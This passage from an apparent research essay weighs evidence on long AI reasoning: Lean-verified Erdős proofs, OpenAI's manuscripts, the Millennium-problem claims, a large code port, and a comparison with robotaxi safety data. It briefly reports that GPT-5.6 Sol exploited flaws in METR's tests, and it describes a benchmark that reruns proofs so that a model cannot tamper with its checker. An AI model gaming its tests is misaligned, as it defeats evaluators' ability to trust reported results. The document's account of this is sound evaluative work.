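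The finding is also weaker on METR's newer set of tasks. Zhao could compare separate batches for only five of the ten strongest models, and the hazard seemed to rise for three. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the evidence was unclear for all ten. Zhao does not correct for the many comparisons in the paper. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and takes responsibility for having checked their work.

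Zhao suggests settling the question by stopping the same long task at several points, running each shortened version many times, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers. The running sum already allows this because it repeats the same simple step every turn. A day-long programming task is harder to test this way because researchers would have to decide when a half-finished program counts as correct so far.

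## Checking long proofs, programs and research projects

Finished programs and proofs are much easier to judge than half-finished ones. If a proof has ten thousand steps and each one follows from earlier ones, whoever produced it has sustained a long chain of reasoning. Critics said in 2023 that language models couldn't do this, so even one genuine example would refute the strongest form of their claim.

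Whether an example shows that a model can sustain a long chain of reasoning depends on how the work was done. A person may have supplied the main idea, or divided the job into pieces so small that none needed a long chain. Someone may have corrected the model's mistakes before publication, or a company may have tried hundreds of problems and announced only the few that went well.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the mathematician Terence Tao made similar complaints in a 2026 lecture. He said that "successes are announced and failures are not" and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the extent of human guidance. His complaints suggest asking about failures, as well as these three details, when assessing any such claim.

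| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who set the plan? | If a person chose the approach, the result is mainly evidence about execution |
| What checked the steps? | A check on every step rules out hidden errors, but it also helps the model repair them along the way |
| How many attempts did it take? | Success in two tries out of three shows some reliability, while one in 4,000 shows only that success is possible |
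| What did people discard? | Unreported failures make the success rate look higher, and rejected drafts may conceal a person's judgement |

### What Lean certifies

Many recent claims in mathematics rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but a strict checker rejects any proof that relies on it.

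A checker like this largely removes the problem of compounding errors. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake is less than one in 10^45. If Lean rejects each wrong step immediately and the model can retry it, the model needs about 1,111 attempts at individual steps to finish the proof.

This assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. Retrying won't help much if the model keeps making the same mistake, as o4-mini did on a few moves of Checkers Jumping. Lean also can't detect when a valid step doesn't help complete the proof, so the model or a person still has to find a plan.

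Someone must also check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the other three concerned the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim is still open for a third.

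A Lean proof also does not show that an accompanying paper in English is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user offered GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user asked for the argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the user's own argument was wrong.

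### From known answers to open problems

Before models could solve open problems, researchers mostly tested them on problems with known answers. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

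The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But these errors can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

The Tier 4 score depends only on final answers. Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that a model could get multiplication problems right despite errors in its written steps. This is less likely when the answer is hard to guess, but a high Tier 4 score is still only indirect evidence of sound reasoning.

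Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, which Epoch also runs, requires the whole proof. Bloom maintains a website that lists all the problems Erdős is known to have posed. From the 652 that were still open, he selected 68 conjectures that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt, without human help, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has mathematical tools, a memory and an offline library of 476,000 papers, and it can delegate work to copies of itself.

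The checking software compares the model's statement with a trusted copy and allows no extra axioms. It also reruns the whole proof in a separate environment, so the model can't succeed by tampering with its own copy of Lean. This matters because METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its tests.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the table combines these with the official run.

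| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of a success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 h |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 h |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 h |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 h |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 h |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | | |

Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the official score. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but this cost more than $300 at its actual prices.

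Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. He traced the question to 1931, when he was 18. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, whatever fraction is chosen, the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2^n if the set is large enough.

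These five solutions are some of the best evidence that a model can sustain long reasoning. People chose the problems and wrote the formal statements, but the model worked on each problem for many hours without being told how to solve it. Lean checked every step of the final proofs, and the researchers reported the failures. No solution had appeared anywhere before, although a new proof may rely heavily on ideas from earlier papers.

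Success depended much more on the problem than on luck. Astra solved five problems at least once, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on those five and in none of the 172 attempts on the others. Successes clustered similarly in METR's repeated runs. A model can therefore complete one long proof reliably and still fail at nearly every other problem of comparable importance.

The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. That may be cheap for an important theorem, but the $47 cost of Astra's disproof of problem 74 is misleading on its own.

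The need to write everything in Lean may also have hidden some successes, because a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model solved it with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

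By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had solved many of those 17 in a single release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts from a model that OpenAI had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they form 372 families, since one result may come with consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

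The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the results. If so, a person could not have divided most of these problems into small steps for the model. One of the exceptions, a result about the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the usual procedure, and people edited its write-up to make it more readable.

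Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's claims more closely in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. This matters because a model might find a counterexample by searching through many candidates, whereas a general proof has to connect a chain of arguments.

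If all 372 results are correct, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues compare this with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The new rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other, less interesting problems. OpenAI has not published the thousands of failures. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked it to release them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

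It is also unclear whether people chose all of the problems. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed some itself. If it did, the selection could favour problems that suit the model. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, leaving 719. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, a small mistake that can invalidate everything after it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, but note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

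OpenAI had formalized the main results of about 300 of the manuscripts (42%) in Lean. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some serious errors, and he worried most about the proofs without a Lean version. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that the model could complete many research-level arguments by itself, but how many it completed correctly will remain uncertain until people or software have checked the rest.

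Some of a model's plan can also come from papers it has read. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Finding a published proof doesn't require a long chain of mathematical reasoning, but combining published ideas into a new proof may require a very long one.

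### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Between September and November 2026, mathematicians and AI companies announced four results on three of them.

| Claim | Announced | What people outside the team have checked | What was still missing in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | 8 September | The public Lean proof and parts of the paper | A demonstration that the written proof is correct |
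| OpenAI on the existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five physicists matched the Lean statement to the problem | The 1,147-page written proof |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster on Navier–Stokes | 20 November | Nothing reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |
| Alpöge and Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Several programs accepted every Lean step | A written proof, and a reported outside check that the formal statement matches the problem |

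The Clay problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that it can, in a finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages.

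Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and it uses a different infinite sum. Another estimate, for the pressure in the fluid, differs in form and proof. The Lean code therefore does not certify the paper's argument, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong.

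Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even if Hansen is right, the paper still needs the same review as any other.

The result is weaker evidence of how far one model can reason alone, because OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computation. Human mathematicians were also close to a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If the allegation is true, part of the plan came from people.

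The physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills claim confirmed on 10 November that about a million lines of Lean proved the intended statement, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. Lean does not check this, so people have to. The physicists did not claim to understand the written proof fully. OpenAI had chosen the committee, but it published the Lean code, so others can check it. The proof covers only the first half of the Clay problem, which is to show that the theory is mathematically well founded.

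The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and published 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof checkers, which all accepted it. A shared bug in the checkers is very unlikely, so the main remaining risk is that the statement written in Lean differs from the real hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted a few days later that no one outside the team had reported checking whether the two match.

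Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand, so the model evidently did more than fill in routine details.

The number of lines doesn't show how long the essential argument is, because a Lean file may have to prove a lot of known mathematics first. At the ratio of lines to pages in the proof about unit distances, 17 million lines would correspond to about 255 pages. There is no reason to expect the same ratio here, but the comparison shows how misleading it would be to count every line as a new step of reasoning.

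### Translating half a million lines of code

Software seldom comes with a proof that it works, so programmers test it by running it on chosen examples and comparing the results with what should happen. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, already had such tests when its creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In July 2026 he reported that the port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer and about 50 automated workflows.

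These figures are not independent, since Sumner wrote Bun and works for Anthropic, the AI developer that bought it in 2025. His account is still strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only write short pieces of code. Errors at the rate Newman found in GPT-4's answers would have made the new version unusable unless something had caught nearly all of them.

Bun's existing tests did much of the checking. A test that runs a JavaScript program and examines the output doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same test can check both the old version and the new one. When a test fails, the agent learns that something is wrong and gets a clue about where to look. It also helps that the tests existed before the port, because an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, and then every test will pass even though the program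 is wrong.

Tests check only the cases somebody thought of. A program may pass all of them and still have a rare memory fault or code that nobody can maintain. Tests are therefore weaker than Lean, which checks that a theorem holds in every case it covers.

The old program also provided most of the plan, because its developers had already decided what Bun should do, how to divide it into parts and how to deal with odd cases. When an agent was unsure what a function should do, it could read the original. Someone building a new program has to make these decisions first, and may learn only weeks later that an early one was a mistake.

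A port is also easier to divide, because two files can often go to different agents as long as both keep to the same interfaces, much as MAKER split up the Tower of Hanoi. Porting 535,496 lines therefore doesn't take a chain of that many dependent steps. The hardest part may have been keeping the pieces consistent, and the size of the port isn't evidence of how much of that work the engineer did.

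### Research without an answer key

Outside formal proofs and tested programs, people usually have to judge the work themselves, which takes a lot of labour even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. The organizers ran four AI systems on these problems and got 39 written proofs, which thirty expert referees reviewed without knowing their source. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

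The referees judged whether each proof was correct, new and clearly written. Their judgments are more subjective than a check in Lean, and organizers would have to repeat the process for every new model. But referees can accept an argument that would be very laborious to formalize, and they can notice when a valid argument doesn't address the intended question.

Both kinds of test start with a question somebody has already found. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the crucial intermediate claims is often harder than proving them. Someone who gives a model those claims has done some of the planning, even if the model writes every line of the proof.

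In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) left more of the planning to the model. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

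This fits the difference between execution and planning in the smaller tests. An experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question, and no program will report that failure. But two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Knowing their own approach to the question may also have made the original authors less receptive to a different answer. Blind referees, as in First Proof, would reduce that risk. Opus 4.8 was also no longer Anthropic's best model by the autumn.

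OpenAI has many more cases from its own research. It reported in September 2026 that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened in more than half of those its agents completed successfully. If that share still held in October, when OpenAI put the success rate on such tasks at 35%, agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help.

OpenAI chose the tasks and defined success, so outsiders can't easily check either figure. A simple count of interventions treats answering a short question the same as replacing a bad plan. Counts of how often safety drivers take over from self-driving cars have the same problem. A cautious supervisor may also step in when the agent would soon have found its own mistake. OpenAI could measure how much the agents depend on people by running a random sample of tasks without intervention and comparing the results with those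 of the other tasks.

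## What the record of self-driving cars shows

In 2023, when self-driving cars had hardly begun to operate without a human driver, Sutskever and Marcus both compared language models with them and drew opposite lessons. By June 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough driving to judge how far the cars have progressed beyond the conditions that first suited them, and whether the comparison was a good one.

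### What "driverless" means

SAE International, an engineering association, ranks automated driving by how much a person still has to do. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, a Level 2 system needs a driver who watches the road all the time, and a Level 3 system needs one who can take over when asked. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive under all conditions, and nobody has built one. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is the research institute of American car insurers.)

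A Level 4 car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it is approved to drive. A claim about such a car therefore has two parts, how well it drives and how large its domain is. A company can improve the car's driving performance by restricting it to a smaller domain.

People help these cars in two ways. During testing, someone sits behind the wheel, and testers count a disengagement whenever that person takes over or the system hands back control. When no one is behind the wheel, remote workers help. If a Waymo can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and send a question to a remote worker, who picks the lane or draws a path for the car to follow. Tesla's remote workers can also drive the car themselves, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

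### From one good ride to 15 cities

Self-driving cars gave good demonstrations early in their development. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986. In about 2014 he took a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo, and he thought the technology was very close. But a car that fails on one ride in ten would usually give a perfect ride too, so he had learned little from one ride about how the car would do on the next thousand.

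Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The industry had expected much more by then. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls that Fiat Chrysler announced in 2018 that it would sell Waymo up to 62,000 minivans, and says the mood in AI now resembles that of 2018. In September 2026 Waymo had just over 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

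Still, Waymo's service grew quickly once it had started. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and Liberal.gr's *Waymo* gives 500,000 in early 2026. Waymo (2023) reported on the company's first million driverless miles early that year. Three years later, the company was driving about 50 million in a single quarter. It is still much smaller than Uber, which provides more than a million rides an hour, over twice as many as Waymo provides in a week.

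Growth has slowed recently, at least in California. Citing the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that rides in September 2026 were 50% above the year before but only about 8% above the previous peak in April.

Other companies did worse. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023. In October that year, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended the robotaxi project in December 2024. Pulling over after a collision is normally right, but as with GPT-4 and the goat, one unusual fact made the usual move wrong.

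Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles from July to November. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, but Tesla also has to report minor collisions that most people would never report to the police. A fairer comparison is with Waymo, which reported 6.0 contacts of any kind per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, a third of Tesla's rate of 18. But nine crashes are too few for a precise rate, and the two companies drove in different cities.

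Tesla launched a service with its purpose-built Cybercab in September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two with injuries happened on test runs with a driver. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from these eight crashes.

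### Crash rates inside the domain

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The human rates come from police records for the same counties, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, the company also adjusts for the 32% that people don't report. The table covers all driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
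|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's own staff developed this method, but they published it in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can rerun the numbers from public data.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81%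 lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The San Francisco figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so they may both be right. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did, and that other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often.

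Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects the main criticisms. The average human driver may be distracted or driving an old car, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from good automatic brakes instead of better decisions. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, adds that such totals can understate edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles yet for a separate estimate of deaths. These criticisms raise reasonable doubts about the size of the advantage, but two analyses with similar results for injuries make its existence hard to doubt. Marcus was right that odd situations would keep turning up, but on the streets where Waymo has driven most, they no longer make its cars more dangerous than human drivers.

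But people still help the cars. Karpathy suspected that instead of removing drivers, companies had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. According to the California data, remote workers helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. That rate, 4.9 per 1,000 miles, was the same as in the previous quarter, even though collisions per mile fell by about 40%.

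Waymo's cars are much more reliable at avoiding injury crashes than at driving without remote help. The average California ride is 4.25 miles. At Waymo's overall rates, a ride of that length has about one chance in 350,000 of ending in an injury crash and one in 48 of including a stop for remote help. The corresponding success rates are above 99.999% and about 98%. Much of the cars' safety may come from detecting when they can't determine what to do and having a person available to help.

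### A range that widens and sometimes shrinks

Waymo's service has grown since 2020 from part of one desert city to 15 cities. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September 2026. It snows in Denver, but Waymo's crash figures come from five areas without appreciable snow, so we can't tell from them how the cars will handle it.

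Waymo's cars have had more trouble on freeways. The company began driving on them in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In the spring of 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo stopped all freeway driving in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June through a software update. Freeway driving resumed on 30 July, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

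The update apparently wasn't enough. Hale (2026), citing an NHTSA filing, reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that there was another recall in November after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. If Hale is right, the cars are off the freeways again and the company has no final fix.

Waymo had said in May that its cars drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The cars had also been driving on freeways for months. They had trouble with construction zones on freeways, which a checklist that listed "construction" and "freeways" separately would have missed. The large number of successes is also weak evidence that the cars could handle the combination, because most of those 10,000 zones were probably on ordinary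 streets.

Floods also led Waymo to restrict its service. In April an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The fault was in the car's decision, since its sensors had detected the water. Waymo first narrowed the approved domain to exclude more conditions in which a car might meet water on a fast road. In May floodwater in Atlanta trapped another car and delayed a few more, and Waymo paused its service there.

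Even a known problem can come back. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now looking into another such case, from January 2026.

The range of conditions in which self-driving cars can operate has widened unevenly since 2023. Expansion to new cities has been fastest, perhaps because one city's streets have a lot in common with another's. Fast roads, floods and temporary closures have been harder, and Waymo has responded to failures by withdrawing from those conditions until it had a fix. This is close to the mixed case, in which a technology works in more and more places but always has exceptions.

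### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 why a perfect ride in 2014 didn't lead to driverless cars everywhere soon after. He called the work a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years, with more to go. He expected the same in any field where failure does serious harm, including software that holds people's private data, but not in casual programming.

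If failures are independent, each extra nine of reliability multiplies the length of an unbroken run by ten, as in the p^n formula. Two or three nines in five years would therefore double the distance between failures every six to nine months. METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every four to seven months, so the progress Karpathy describes has much the same shape as METR's curve, although people usually hear his argument as pessimistic. AI agents may be improving somewhat faster than the cars did. Karpathy's count of nines was only a rough recollection, so the comparison can't support much more than that.

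The number of nines a job needs matters more. Human drivers have an injury crash about once in 62,000 rides of 4.25 miles, so a robotaxi needs nearly five nines to match them. METR reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, both below one nine (90%). A model can improve greatly on those measures and still be far too unreliable to do a job like driving unsupervised. Many jobs don't need five nines, though. An agent that finds one good proof in three attempts is still useful to a researcher, who can discard the other two.

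Karpathy expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like employees. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi objects to this pace. He argues that the next ten years shouldn't resemble the last ten, because progress and investment are speeding up and AI already does some of the work of improving AI. This is compatible with the march of nines, in which each nine takes a fixed amount of work, however fast people or machines can do it.

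Waymo's record is a poor test of whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort. Waymo (2026) put its reduction in injury crashes at 82% in March 2026, and the figure was still 82% in June. Both figures are cumulative, so they would hide a recent improvement. But another nine would mean a tenfold drop in crashes, and no drop that large is visible. The company seems to have spent much of its effort on driving in more places at roughly the same level of safety.

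### The missing robotaxis

Another argument is that general AI is probably not close, because Level 5 cars did not exist in 2023 and still don't. Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, and driving needs far less knowledge than law or physics. If AI that can do nearly all human work were coming by 2030 or 2035, one might expect AI to learn to drive early on.

One reply to this argument is that AI can change a lot in a decade. In December 2011, 12 years before people were making the argument, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom had not yet appeared. Another reply is that anyone who had used a language model in 2023 already knew it was unreliable and didn't need evidence from self-driving cars. Self-driving cars have also spread slowly for reasons other than their software, such as the cost of the cars and the reluctance of city governments.

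I think the best reply is what has happened since.

The argument assumes that AI would master driving before harder intellectual work because people find driving easier. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had settled five of Erdős's open conjectures, while the best robotaxis were still avoiding flooded roads. Since AI did not follow the expected order, the lack of a Level 5 car is weak evidence of how well a model can reason through a proof. It still counts against any claim that AI can already do everything people can, including driving.

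### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Much of the difference comes from what happens after a mistake.

| | Robotaxi in traffic | Proof in Lean | Agent acting on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it try again? | Rarely, because the moment has passed | Yes, until the budget runs out | Only if it can undo the action |
| What checks a step before it counts? | The car's own software | The Lean kernel | Sometimes a test or a person, often nothing |
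| Time to decide | Often less than a second | Hours or days | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Cost of a bad mistake | Injury or death | Wasted computation | Lost data, money or private information |
| Can it stop safely? | Usually, though it may block the road | Always | Usually, unless it is halfway through a change |

A language model can attempt a problem several times and keep the best answer, which a self-driving car can't do at a junction. Retries can make the system more reliable than a single attempt by the model. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in half of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker never accepts a wrong answer. In ten attempts, the model will succeed at least once 99.9% of the time.

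The comparison also favours the cars because a long drive is mostly a series of short decisions. What a car does at mile 100 rarely depends on what it did at mile 3, whereas a proof depends on its early steps throughout. Millions of safe miles therefore show that a system can keep its hazard rate low for a long time, which is only part of what a long chain of reasoning requires. The driving record provides evidence about reliability and unfamiliar conditions, but very little about planning.

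Agents with access to live systems are much more like self-driving cars. An agent that sends a payment, deletes a customer's records or changes the settings of a running server may be unable to undo the action. Other people also react to what it does. Karpathy's nines apply fully to these agents, and a score that allows several attempts will overstate how safe it is to leave them unsupervised.

Such an agent lacks a safeguard that a Waymo has. The car can compare its position with a map and refuse a trip to a street outside its domain, but nobody has mapped the problems on which a language model is reliable. The car-wash question and Newman's riddle both looked ordinary. A model that doesn't detect that a problem is unfamiliar won't slow down or ask for help.

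Stopping has drawbacks too. SFist reports that disabled Waymos probably contributed to heavy traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask a question does no harm, but its supervisor has little time for anything else.

### What to measure

Several measurements used for self-driving cars would also work for language models, including the number of failures per unit of unattended work, such as serious errors per 1,000 hours in which nobody steps in. If errors occur at a constant rate, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without a serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks is far too small to do this for rare but serious mistakes.

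A count of mistakes should separate them by severity. About 41% of the collisions Waymo reports changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour, and a passenger would learn very little from a total that combined these with collisions that caused serious injuries. Likewise, an agent fails whether it misspells a file name or deletes the file, but an employer cares far more about the deletion.

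Developers should also list the test conditions in advance: the kinds of task, the tools, the harness, the permissions and the length of unattended work. The gap between Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two harnesses shows how much such conditions can matter. If a developer later excludes a condition, as Waymo did with some fast roads after the flood, it should say so, because otherwise the effect of narrowing the domain can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Testers should also combine conditions, since cars that could handle roadworks elsewhere had trouble with the closed freeway lanes.

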